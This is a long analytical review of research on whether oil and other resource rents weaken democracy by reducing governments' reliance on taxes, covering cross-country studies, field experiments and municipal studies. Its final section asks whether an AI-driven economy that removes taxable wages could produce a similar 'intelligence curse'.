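### Oil exports and taxes, 1971–97

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He estimated that oil exports equal to about 45 per cent of GDP, as in Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola in the mid-1990s, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points over five years. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, as one would expect if the problem is rent that goes to the state.

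The same oil exports would do more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. In a country of 20 million people, new exports of $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. This difference arises largely because oil is measured as a share of GDP, and $10 billion is a smaller share of a larger economy, so it is weak evidence for the income version of the taxed-economy thesis. Ross did not separately test whether higher income reduces the harm from oil.

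Ross tested the role of taxation using data from 104 countries. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services scored higher on democracy, by 0.2 points for every additional 10 percentage points of revenue from these taxes. Taking taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so low taxation might explain about a sixth of oil's harm to democracy. The true figure could be higher, because taxes on profits can include taxes on oil companies, which are resource revenue. But the effects of oil and minerals were no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time.

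In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Ross tested two versions of the bargaining argument on another sample of 113 countries over the same years. He found support for the version in which people demand representation when taxes rise relative to the services they get in return, but not for the version in which higher taxes alone are enough.

Suppose a government raises taxes from 20 to 25 per cent of income and spends the extra money on schools that people value. According to the second version, it should face little new pressure. It should face more pressure if it leaves taxes at 20 per cent and cuts services. A government with oil money can therefore tax people and still avoid their demands by giving them more than they pay in taxes, as Trinidad and Tobago did for many households in the 1970s. A large taxed economy would then do little to make the government accountable while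 the rents were plentiful.

### How democratic would oil states have been without oil?

Rich countries are usually more democratic than poor ones. In *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005), Herb argued that oil exporters should not be judged against other countries with the same income, because many exporters would have been poor without oil. When he used an estimate of GDP that left out resource wealth, the negative link between resources and democracy disappeared.

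For example, suppose a dictatorship has an income of $10,000 per person, of which oil provides $8,000. Most countries with that income might be democracies, but perhaps only a third of those with $2,000 are. If the country would have had $2,000 per person without oil, it probably would not have been a democracy without oil either. Equatorial Guinea fits this description well, since it was a poor dictatorship before its oil boom.

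Subtracting oil from GDP does not show what a country would have earned without it. Oil can push up wages and the exchange rate until other exporters go out of business, in which case the remaining $2,000 is too low. But spending oil money supports shops and builders, which makes the figure too high. Herb's correction weakens the evidence for a curse, but it depends on an estimate of income without oil, which nobody can observe.

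### Does non-tax revenue protect democracies too?

Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that non-tax revenue protects democracy. If governments stay accountable because they need taxes, it should endanger democracy instead. He measured non-tax revenue as everything a government spent beyond what it collected in tax, which includes aid and borrowing as well as income from state companies. His data covered 118 countries between 1973 and 2001, and the outcome was any large change in how democratic a country was, in either direction.

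Morrison found that countries with more non-tax revenue per person were more stable. When this revenue fell from a very high level to a very low one, a large political change became 2.3 times as likely in a fairly typical dictatorship and almost 13 times as likely in a democracy. Morrison also found that democracies with more non-tax revenue collected less income tax, which falls mainly on the rich, while dictatorships with more of it spent more on health, education and welfare. The lower income tax in democracies fits Dunning's theory that rents can make the rich less hostile to majority rule.

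This directly challenges the revenue version of the thesis, but non-tax revenue is a poor measure of resource rents. Its correlation with oil exports as a share of GDP was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two moved together exactly. Non-tax revenue also includes borrowing, which is a particular problem because lenders prefer stable governments. Investors who expect a democracy to collapse may stop lending to it, so its non-tax revenue would fall shortly before the collapse.

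### Two centuries of oil, or only the last few decades

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income grew. In the main test of oil income, which covered 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight of them, moved together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

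Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that the data for most of those two centuries contain hardly any information about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person, at 2007 prices, before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the early profit. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that nationalisations raised governments' share of profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

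From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Oil exporters did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. Examining the 53 countries in isolation could not reveal this difference because they were all oil exporters.

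The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change in oil's effect is dated to 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Even with the later date, oil accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries.

The timing supports the revenue version of the thesis. Oil seems to have become harmful only once governments received most of the money, so the harm probably came from the revenue and not from having an oil industry. But Andersen and Ross concede they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. Many oil exporters are in the Middle East, which mostly missed the spread of democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, perhaps partly for reasons other than oil. Smith and Waldner also suggest that the curse may exist only in certain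 periods or places.

### Measuring tax reliance directly

All these studies had trouble measuring where governments got their money. Haber and Menaldo had figures for only 18 countries on how much governments relied on resource revenue, and international databases often counted company tax on oil firms as ordinary taxation. Prichard and colleagues used an early version of the Government Revenue Dataset to separate resource revenue from other taxes in more than 150 countries from 1990 to 2010. They calculated tax reliance by dividing taxes outside the resource sector by all government revenue except aid. Their measure of non-tax revenue includes fees and profits from state companies, but most of the variation in it comes from natural resources.

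In 29 countries, taxes outside the resource sector supplied less than 60 per cent of revenue on average. Only three of these, Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela, scored at least 50 out of 100 for democracy, which is a very lenient standard. Trinidad and Tobago is not on the list, though it might well belong there because energy has supplied about half of its revenue over the long run. Adding it would still make only four democracies among 30 countries.

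Part of that pattern could reflect other differences between the countries, so Prichard and colleagues also estimated the effect of changes in revenue in several ways. One, the dynamic method, predicts a country's democracy score from its score and revenue a year earlier, and uses still older figures to reduce the risk that the estimate reflects democracy's effect on revenue. Another, the country-by-country method, estimates the long-run relationship separately in each country and averages the results. This allows the relationship to differ between countries, but it cannot show whether revenue influences democracy or democracy influences revenue.

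The table shows the long-run changes in a score out of 100 that their estimates imply.

| Change in revenue | Dynamic method | Country-by-country method |
|---|---|---|
| Tax reliance rises by 10 percentage points | +12 | +2 |
| Non-tax revenue rises by 10% of GDP | −22 | −16 |
| Taxes outside the resource sector rise by 10% of GDP | −19, on weak evidence | +5, but could easily be zero |

Senegal and Nigeria illustrate the first row. Taxes supplied 91 per cent of revenue in Senegal and 22 per cent in Nigeria. If Senegal came to rely on taxes as little as Nigeria, its score would fall by 11 points in the first year under the dynamic method. In each later year, 87 per cent of the existing loss would carry over and another 11 points would be added, so the loss would reach about 42 points after five years and eventually about 80, the difference between the United States and Morocco. Under the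 country-by-country method, the whole loss would be 14 points, roughly the difference between Malawi and Niger in 2010.

Both methods suggest that tax reliance matters, but their estimates of how much differ enormously. The larger estimate is very sensitive to the 87 per cent of the loss that carries over each year. If only 80 per cent carried over, the total would be 55 points. The larger estimate also fits Norway badly, because a fall of 30 percentage points in tax reliance, which is in the range of what Norway has experienced since oil, should eventually have led to a 36-point loss, yet its democracy remained intact. An average across countries need not hold in each one, but defenders of the thesis should not rely on the larger estimate.

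### Fewer rents or more taxes?

The harm from non-tax revenue is much better established than any benefit from taxes. The two methods produced similar estimates for non-tax revenue, and the results barely changed when Prichard and colleagues left out the OPEC countries, the Middle East or the rich OECD countries. They also applied Haber and Menaldo's method to about 150 countries instead of 18, and again found that non-tax revenue did long-run harm. For taxes, the estimates ranged from significantly positive to significantly negative, and most were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

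This asymmetry matters because tax reliance, the share of taxes in a state's combined income from taxes and rents, can rise either because rents fall or because taxes grow. If a state collects 15 per cent of GDP in taxes and another 15 per cent in rents, its tax reliance is 50 per cent. It reaches 75 per cent if rents fall to 5 per cent of GDP, or if rents stay the same and taxes triple to 45 per cent. The evidence gives good reason to expect more democracy when rents fall, but not when taxes grow.

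The taxed-economy thesis depends on something closer to the second case, in which taxes offset large rents, but these estimates do not show this offset. They better fit the other mechanism, in which rents do harm by paying for patronage and repression.

A large non-resource economy might still have helped even if governments didn't tax it. Rents of $10 billion are 20 per cent of GDP in an economy of $50 billion, but only 5 per cent in an economy of $200 billion. If the harm depends on the size of rents relative to GDP, as these estimates assume, then farms, factories and offices reduce it by adding to GDP. This argument is closer to the income version of the thesis than to the revenue version.

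Revenue bargaining may still happen despite the mixed results for taxes. If taxpayers refuse to pay until the ruler gives them a parliament, tax revenue falls before democracy improves, and lower taxes may appear to lead to democracy in a statistical model. A ruler might also call elections first, hoping to collect more tax later. And high taxes can reflect an efficient state, which may help a dictator stay in power as much as it helps a democracy survive. Prichard and colleagues discuss all three possibilities, but their data cannot show how common each is.

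### Countries that were already democratic

The results differ between dictatorships and democracies. In one set of estimates, a dictatorship with non-tax revenue of 2 per cent of GDP had a 4.2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in any year. The chance was 1.6 per cent at 10 per cent of GDP and 0.4 per cent at 20 per cent. If those chances stayed constant for a decade, about 35 in 100 dictatorships would become democracies at the 2 per cent revenue level, compared with 15 at the 10 per cent level and 4 at the 20 per cent level.

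Non-tax revenue had no clear effect on whether existing democracies survived, except in some estimates that allowed five years for an effect. Wiens, Poast and Clark had also found that oil income prolonged dictatorships but had little effect on democracies. *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares countries that discovered oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Discoveries often harmed democracy, but generally not in countries that were already democratic. These findings support the view that Norway escaped the resource curse because it had its institutions before it found oil.

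Taxes may matter more in democracies, however, which is the best support for the taxed-economy thesis in the work of Prichard and colleagues. A democracy that got 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes had a less than 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, compared with about 7 per cent for one that got 20 per cent. A democracy with large rents (non-tax revenue at 20 per cent of GDP) but an average level of taxation had only about a 2 per cent chance. The danger seems to come from combining large rents with very low taxes, which would explain how a country like Norway could have large rents and remain a democracy.

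The 7 per cent estimate is imprecise, though, and the true risk could be anywhere from zero to almost 19 per cent a year. The sample contains only 16 changes from democracy to dictatorship. Botswana and Timor-Leste also had large rents and low taxes, and neither became a dictatorship.

In a later version of the study, published in 2018, Prichard and colleagues concluded that resource wealth was bad for democracy and did not merely stabilise whatever government a country had, as Morrison had argued. They also attributed the curse mainly to oil, because governments are better at turning oil into revenue than other minerals. Ross had found in 2001 that minerals were at least as harmful as oil. If the later finding is right, Botswana and Chile are less surprising exceptions than Norway, since Botswana exported diamonds and Chile exported copper. But the explanation about revenue does not fit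 Botswana, whose government collected nearly all of the country's diamond rent.

### Which came first?

Accountable governments may find it easier to collect taxes, because people comply more willingly when they have some say over the money and because voters demand expensive services. Prichard and colleagues found signs of this in that a country's democracy score in one year helped predict its taxes in the next, and the reverse was also true. Dictators may also scare off investors in non-oil industries, leaving the state more reliant on oil.

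Using last year's revenue to explain this year's democracy only partly solves the problem, since a government may raise taxes because it already plans to hold elections. A better solution would be to find something that changes a government's revenue but could not affect its politics in any other way. Researchers have tried natural disasters abroad, which push up oil prices, and manufacturing's share of exports. Prichard and colleagues consider neither fully convincing. Disasters mostly show the effects of a short-lived price rise, while a large manufacturing sector may create a middle class that wants democracy for reasons unrelated to government revenue.

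### Decades of little change

Political institutions and sources of revenue both change slowly. Saudi Arabia was an oil-funded monarchy in both 1990 and 2010, so comparing those years shows almost nothing about what oil did to its politics. Its democracy score was also already near the minimum. When Prichard and colleagues limited one test to countries that had moved between democracy and dictatorship, they were left with only 29 countries and had excluded almost all the major resource producers.

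Comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden provides plenty of variation, but the two countries differ in religion, region, history and much else. Researchers therefore have to choose between fairer tests with little variation and tests with more variation that other differences can more easily distort. The evidence for a curse is strongest in methods that use long-term differences in levels and weakest in those that use changes from year to year. Prichard and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because the theory concerns decades of dependence. That is reasonable, but differences between countries that last for decades are also the hardest to attribute to a single cause.

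The scores are also a weak measure of whether citizens control public money, because they mostly record elections and limits on the executive. Control of public money is the kind of accountability that best matched tax reliance in the individual cases. With other measures, including a World Bank index of accountability, the results held up fairly well in the dynamic method but mostly not in the country-by-country method.

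### Few democracies with very large rents

Only 18 countries in the data collected an average of at least 13 per cent of GDP from sources other than tax, and two of them, Botswana and Timor-Leste, met the lenient standard for democracy. The democracy index does not cover very small states, so it omits Nauru, one of the few other places that combined elections with almost no taxes. Estimates of what happens to a democracy that collects hardly any tax are therefore based on very few examples.

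At rent levels above those of most countries, the results depend on assuming that each additional amount of rent does as much harm as the last. With that assumption, the dynamic method implies that an increase in non-tax revenue from 1.5 per cent of GDP to 60 per cent, about the highest level in the data, would eventually lower a country's democracy score by 127 points on a 100-point scale.

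## What experiments and local studies show

The effect of taxation is hard to isolate by comparing countries, because countries such as Senegal and Nigeria differ in many other ways. Experiments can isolate it by taxing some people at random and not others. For revenue bargaining to work, people who pay tax have to demand more of the government, and officials have to respond. Experiments have mostly tested whether taxpayers make these demands, while evidence on how officials respond comes mainly from comparing local governments.

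### A pretend tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment in Blora, a poor farming district on Java that has oil and gas and gets most of its budget from the central government. In the three months before a local election in 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for their time. Half, the windfall group, received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar. The other half received 14,000, but the canvasser took back 4,000 as a pretend tax for the district government, so everyone kept the same amount. Canvassers also showed the taxed group a district budget with 40 per cent of revenue from taxes, and the windfall group one with 80 per cent from central transfers, natural resources and similar sources.

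Within each group, half the participants also learned how the district had spent its money in 2008. It had spent about 30 per cent on programmes and services for citizens, while participants had guessed about 55 per cent. At the end, everyone received a postcard they could use to tell the district government that they were satisfied or that it should do a better job. They had a day to drop it in a mailbox, which was on average ten minutes' walk away.

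The results in the table come from Paler's dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012). "Net demand" is the percentage of people who returned a postcard asking for better government, minus the percentage who returned one saying they were satisfied.

| Outcome | Windfall group | Taxed group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about how the district spends money | 76% | 81% |
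| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Net demand for better government, people not told about spending | 71 | 77 |
| Net demand for better government, people told about spending | 78 | 75 |

The tax made people somewhat more curious about the budget. The five-point difference is about half the gap between people who had finished primary school and people who had not. But telling a canvasser that you are interested takes little effort, and taxed participants were no more likely to walk to the mailbox. They used the postcard to complain more often than untaxed participants only if nobody had told them how the district spent its money. Among people who had been told, taxed participants complained slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance.

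Learning about the district's spending raised interest in the budget at least as much as the tax did, by seven points in the windfall group and eight in the taxed group. The windfall group was no more forgiving of the waste than the taxed group. A government that relies on transfers might therefore face much of the same scrutiny if it had to publish clear accounts.

Paler's experiment may understate the effect of taxation because it mostly compared taxpayers with other taxpayers who had just been reminded that they paid tax. Of the participants, 93 per cent said their household had paid at least one tax in the previous year. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, researchers who reran Paler's data and code matched seven of the eight results they checked. They did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

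### Paying to punish a leader

In 2012 and 2013, Lucy Martin ran games with 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda's capital, to test whether taxation makes people willing to give something up to hold a leader to account. One player, the leader, decided how much of a group fund to pass to a citizen, who could then pay to punish the leader. Some citizens had first earned money and lost part of it to the fund as a tax.

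*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2016) reports that the tax made citizens 12 per cent more willing to punish, and those with the most real-life experience of paying tax 30 per cent more willing. *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, a summary by IPA, which carried out the research, gives the overall effect as 13 per cent.

Martin attributes the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose one citizen earns 10 and pays 4 in tax, while another receives 6 and pays no tax. If the leader gives each of them 2, both end up with 8. The taxed citizen is more likely to be angry, because they have 2 less than they earned, while the other has 2 more than they started with.

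Paler looked for signs of loss aversion in Blora by asking participants about small gambles and found little, perhaps because the tax there was tiny. The Kampala game also gave citizens a punishment that always worked, which many Ugandans lack. The game shows that taxed people want to punish a leader more, but this helps only where they have some means of doing so.

### A real tax in the Congo

The strongest of these experiments involved a real government that had just lost resource revenue. When the Democratic Republic of Congo split up its provinces in 2015, the provincial government based in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a diamond-rich territory. The province's revenue fell by 40 per cent, according to its finance minister. The governor turned to a property tax that the province had rarely tried to collect from ordinary households.

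For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Weigel persuaded the government to choose at random which neighbourhoods to tax first. In 2016 collectors went door to door in those neighbourhoods, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner to pay. Most owners owed about two dollars, roughly a typical household's daily income. The share who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent, and the tax came to supply almost 5 per cent of provincial revenue.

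Weigel then measured whether people tried to influence the government. The province held public meetings about taxes and spending, and residents could also drop an anonymous evaluation of the government in a box in the city centre. Among 2,913 property owners in 356 neighbourhoods, 16 per cent of those in untaxed areas attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation. In taxed areas the share was 5 points higher, an increase of 31 per cent. This was a more demanding test than a survey question, since the fares and lost time cost the average participant about a day's household income. The measurement came on average eight months after the collectors' visit, and Weigel found no sign that the effect faded.

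People who had paid took part about as often as registered owners who had not paid. Non-payers made up 86 per cent of participants in taxed areas, close to their share of all households there. Loss aversion cannot easily explain this, because most participants had not lost anything. Bargaining explains it better, since someone who has not paid can still refuse. About a third of the comments at the meetings were demands for better government in return for taxes, and one resident asked why people should pay when the roads were so bad. But bargaining does not explain why people who had already paid came. Weigel suggests that the campaign may also have convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth influencing.

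Nobody knows whether the province governed better as a result. Weigel did not try to measure this, because a province builds roads and power lines for areas much larger than one neighbourhood and plans its budgets over years. Residents had little power to make it do so, since the country had cancelled its elections in 2016 and 2017. Weigel also points out that the campaign might lead governments to avoid such taxes, because many more people made demands than the small increase in revenue would suggest, and a tax on trade or consumption would have annoyed fewer of them.

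### Ownership without taxation

Taxes may lead people to demand accountability only because they make people feel that public money is theirs. If so, people who feel that oil money is theirs should make the same demands. In *Owning It* (2022), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue that a sense of ownership makes people expect more from the government and want to express anger when it disappoints them. They tested this with games in Ghana and Uganda and a field experiment within a nationally representative survey in Uganda. In all of these studies, people who felt more ownership demanded more accountability.

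Ownership and loss aversion are compatible. *Accountability and taxation* explains that someone who feels that public money is partly theirs may experience its misuse as a loss, while someone else would see only a smaller gain. People can get that feeling from paying tax, but also from a constitution that gives the nation ownership of the oil, or from a newspaper that prints each citizen's share of the oil fund.

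Paler's results give this idea some support. The taxed group thought that 38 per cent of district revenue came from taxes, compared with 10 per cent in the windfall group, and was about 4 percentage points more likely to say that the money belonged to citizens. However, 77 per cent of the windfall group also said this, just after hearing that most of the money came from elsewhere. Most people in Blora evidently did not need a tax to feel that the budget was theirs. The Norwegians who resented the oil fund and the Timorese students who protested against new cars for members of parliament seem to have felt similarly.

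A sense of ownership is a serious alternative to taxation as an explanation for why people make demands of their government, but it doesn't give them bargaining power. A Kuwaiti who believes that the oil belongs to the people can be as angry about waste as any taxpayer, but has nothing to withhold from the government. Paler found that even people in the taxed group felt no more able than those in the windfall group to get the district government to do what they wanted.

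If taxation works by giving people a sense of ownership, taxes they don't notice should have little effect. In a 2020 paper on indirect taxes, de la Cuesta, Martin and their co-authors found that hidden taxes in Ugandan games produced only a limited sense of ownership and made people less willing to punish leaders who gave them little. A survey experiment suggested that Ugandans fail to notice even very common indirect taxes. These findings give some support to the labour-tax version of the thesis and fit the campaign against Trinidad's property tax, but Chile's reliance on VAT suggests that visible taxes are at most helpful, not necessary.

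### Norwegian municipalities with waterfalls

Norway's municipalities run schools, nursing homes and local health care under the same national laws, but some have far more money than others because their rivers are used for hydropower. Bykle, in the southern mountains, had 108,600 kroner per resident in 2007, compared with an average of 30,400. About half of Bykle's money came from taxes on hydropower plants and the right to buy some of their electricity cheaply.

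Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, examined whether richer municipalities use their money less well. To measure this, they divided an index of the quantity and quality of six services by what each municipality spent on them. Their data ran from 2001 to 2007 and covered about 86 per cent of municipalities in a typical year.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a badly run municipality might raise its property tax to pay for its own waste. High revenue would then seem to cause inefficiency, when in fact inefficiency had caused high revenue. To avoid this, Borge and colleagues predicted revenue from factors local politicians could not control. They measured the length of river on slopes steeper than four degrees, weighted it by the volume of water, and combined it with rainfall, the national electricity price and the population ten years earlier. They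 used only the differences in revenue that this prediction could explain.

An extra 1,000 kroner (about 165 dollars) of revenue per resident lowered efficiency by 2.6 points on an index that averages roughly 100. Average revenue in the data was about 23,000 kroner per resident, so this is a rise of around 4 per cent. If spending on the six services rose by the same percentage, the services would still improve, but by less than 2 per cent, because lower efficiency would offset more than half of the extra spending.

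For the rentier argument to hold, hydropower money must do more harm than other money. Borge and colleagues found no sign of this. An extra 1,000 kroner from hydropower was associated with a fall in efficiency of 3.0 points, and the same amount from other sources with a fall of 3.9 points. They call this result preliminary because they could use rivers and rainfall to isolate the effect of hydropower revenue but had nothing equivalent for other revenue.

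The comparison is also a weak test of the taxed-economy thesis because neither kind of revenue involves much bargaining with local taxpayers. "Other revenue" includes grants from the central government, which also effectively sets most local tax rates, so a mayor who wants more money usually has little to negotiate with residents.

*The zero-rent society* combines data on Norwegian municipalities' hydropower and petroleum revenue with five decades of records on mayors' earnings and wealth. The windfalls greatly increased municipal spending, but there was no evidence that mayors used them to get richer. Official records would probably miss hidden bribes or jobs for relatives, so this finding is more convincing about mayors' pay than about favours.

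Residents of the Norwegian municipalities with windfalls also looked for more political information and voted in greater numbers, perhaps because there was more to argue about. Collier's model suggests the opposite, that people are less attentive to money they did not provide. In the earlier decades, when local newspapers were more important, mayors' pay responded less to windfalls where newspaper coverage was greater. This suggests that an informed public can restrain officials who are spending hydropower revenue.

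### Federal money in Brazil

Windfalls had worse effects in Brazil. Brollo, Nannicini, Perotti and Tabellini (2013) studied federal grants to municipalities, which jump at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold is entitled to noticeably more money than an otherwise similar town just below it. They measured corruption using reports from federal audits of municipalities chosen by lottery. They found that larger grants led to more corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor.

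Weigel cites this study, along with work by Gadenne and Martinez, as evidence that local governments in Latin America are less corrupt and provide more when taxes supply a larger share of their revenue. But a town just above a threshold has a lower tax share only because it receives more grant money. Like the cross-country estimates, the study is therefore good evidence that windfalls can do harm, but not that higher taxes would prevent that harm.

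### What a mayor cannot do

In the most serious version of the political resource curse, rents help rulers weaken the institutions that constrain them. A study of municipalities can hardly detect this, because national institutions stay in place whatever happens to local revenue. A Norwegian mayor with a windfall cannot postpone an election, choose the judges or command the police, whereas Kuwait's emir could close the Assembly and Nauru's government could keep its chief justice out of the country.

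Local studies also cannot show how people behave when nobody taxes them. Residents of the Norwegian municipality of Bykle still pay national income tax and VAT. They may follow politics partly because of those taxes, even when the money being spent comes from hydropower. Finding little corruption among Norwegian mayors is therefore weak evidence about a country whose government is funded by resource rents.

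The harm in Brazil is more informative because it occurred even though federal auditors could arrive at any time and federal courts could try the mayor. A national government has no auditor above it, so a similar windfall could do more harm there. But reporters and opposition parties usually watch a president more closely than the mayor of a small town, so the effect could also be smaller.

The experiments also measure only short-term effects. Paler measured most responses during a single visit, and Weigel within about a year of the collectors' arrival, while nitrate duties replaced other taxes in Chile for decades. Residents of Kananga might give up on public meetings after ten years of paying for roads that the province never repairs. People who grow up without taxes might also lose the habit of asking where the money goes. That effect would be much larger than any that experiments of this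 kind could find.

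## Whether the record applies to an economy run by AI

None of the resource booms in the record put most people out of work. Norwegians kept their jobs on the mainland when the oil money arrived, and the state went on taxing their wages. Two works published in 2025 argue that artificial intelligence could eliminate the wages that states tax.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people can threaten those in power, by voting or rebelling, and they are a good investment. A state that builds a school gets some of the money back in taxes from better-paid workers, and a company that treats its engineers well keeps staff who earn it money. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, the school no longer pays for itself. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies, which would sell mainly to other companies and to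 governments. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments depend on their citizens for more than taxes. They also need people to work as soldiers, police, officials and judges. This dependence could weaken without any AI system seizing power. Companies could replace their staff because competitors have done so, and governments could automate their offices to save money, until neither needs many people.

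If taxes turned out to do little to make governments accountable, Drago and Laine's argument would be much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would suffer less, because taxes are only one of several ways they describe governments depending on their citizens. The record can't show what happens when all of these kinds of dependence end at once, because every government in it still needed human soldiers and officials.

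### Norway's institutions and its taxpayers

Drago and Laine describe two main ways to escape the resource curse. A country can build institutions good enough to manage resource revenue, or diversify its economy so that the state has a reason to invest in people's work. They attribute Norway's escape to governance alone and warn that few countries could copy it.

The taxed-economy thesis challenges this account of Norway, which had a diversified economy as well as good institutions. Mainland taxes still supply most of the central government's revenue. If the people who pay those taxes helped keep the institutions honest, an AI economy would remove a check that Norway has always had, and good governance might not be enough without it.

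That challenge is only as strong as the thesis that countries that escaped the resource curse depended on a large taxed non-resource economy. Voters in Timor-Leste repeatedly replaced governments that relied on petroleum money, and nobody can show that Norway's parliament would have weakened without taxpayers. But Norway had both good institutions and a large taxed non-resource economy, so it is a poor precedent for a country that has only good institutions.

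### How AI income differs from oil income

Oil usually belongs to the state, whereas private companies, mostly American and Chinese, own the leading AI systems. Most governments would have no large AI company of their own to tax, so they might lose revenue from wage taxes and get little in return. This is a different problem from having too much easy money. The oil precedents give too optimistic a picture for these governments, because oil exporters at least had the revenue.

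AI income can also move abroad more easily than oil income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by transferring ownership of their digital assets to low-tax countries. They could also run their models in data centres there. In the bargaining model, owners who can leave win concessions, so AI companies might gain the kind of influence that London merchants once had. Courts and property rights may therefore fare better than the oil precedents suggest, because a government would want to keep them reliable for the companies' sake. In the model, though, the government has no reason to extend the same influence to people who have nothing to withhold.

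Oil eventually runs out. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* links falling output to moves towards democracy, and Botswana's government began negotiating over taxes when its diamond revenue shrank. AI income would not run out as oil does, so a government would have less reason to prepare for needing taxpayers again. The income could still shrink if competition pushed the price of AI down towards its cost. People would then get cheaper goods, and there would be less rent for anyone to tax or control.

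The largest difference between oil and AI is their effect on employment, and here even the worst oil states are too optimistic a precedent. An oil field employs few people, but it leaves teachers, builders and shopkeepers with their jobs. AI could replace workers throughout the economy, so the non-resource economy would shrink as the rents grew. Strikes would also lose their force, since oil workers in Trinidad and copper workers in Chile had influence because nobody else could quickly do their jobs.

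The historical cases also give too hopeful a picture of how far soldiers and officials would restrain a government in an economy run by AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have to staff their security forces with people, who may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken that restraint.

Fear of revolt can strongly influence rulers even where there are no elections. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat from below. Eibl and Hertog compare two oil dictatorships with similar rents per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat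 of revolt would protect people from a government that could use AI to detect a revolt early and drones to defeat it.

In other ways, the precedents may be too pessimistic. Many oil exporters were poor dictatorships before their booms, whereas many of the largest AI companies are in the United States, an old democracy. Cross-country studies find little sign that rents destroy established democracies. Demand for human work may also last longer than the argument assumes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, accept that demand for some human services could survive very capable machines. Total wages might even rise while their share of output fell, because output would be so much larger.

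### Gas companies and Israel's regulators

Private owners of a resource can pressure an established democracy even when the state gets most of its money elsewhere. Israel discovered large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010. Ariel Paz-Sawicki describes what followed in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026), a summary of a study with Lior Herman in the journal *Environmental Politics*.

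In 2011 the government raised taxes to double the public's share of gas profits, despite a campaign by the industry and pressure from the Obama administration on behalf of an American company, Noble Energy. It also limited exports to protect domestic supply. In 2015 the competition commissioner wanted to break up the gas companies' monopoly, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90 per cent of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts.

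Paz-Sawicki and Herman interviewed 22 officials, regulators and industry figures and searched public records. They found 32 former public officials who had moved into the gas industry, including three competition commissioners. Gas owners also had stakes in, or business ties with, the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups.

In 2023 V-Dem downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. Paz-Sawicki and Herman suggest that gas made existing problems worse, but do not claim to have proved it. Israel's democracy was also under strain from the occupation of the Palestinians, rising ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions.

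The example fits poorly with the taxed-economy thesis. Company taxes of every kind, including those on gas, supplied only 12.3 per cent of Israel's tax revenue in 2023, so the state depended heavily on ordinary taxpayers throughout. The gas companies still hired regulators and bought influence over the news. AI companies could do the same long before their taxes supplied much of the government's revenue.

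### A budget without wages

Current tax figures give a rough idea of how far tax reliance could fall. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that in 2023 social contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, and personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent. Some of that income tax falls on pensions, benefits and investments, but in 24 of the 29 countries that gave the OECD (2025) a breakdown, at least 60 per cent came from employees' earnings, and the self-employed paid more. If four-fifths of income tax falls on work, labour taxes, including small payroll taxes, come to about 46 per cent of tax revenue.

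Suppose wages fall by 90% and the government replaces the lost labour taxes by taxing AI companies. The table sets today's tax revenue at 100 and treats taxes on AI companies like resource revenue. In the last column, the government also replaces people's lost take-home pay.

| | Today | AI taxes replace labour taxes | AI taxes also replace take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
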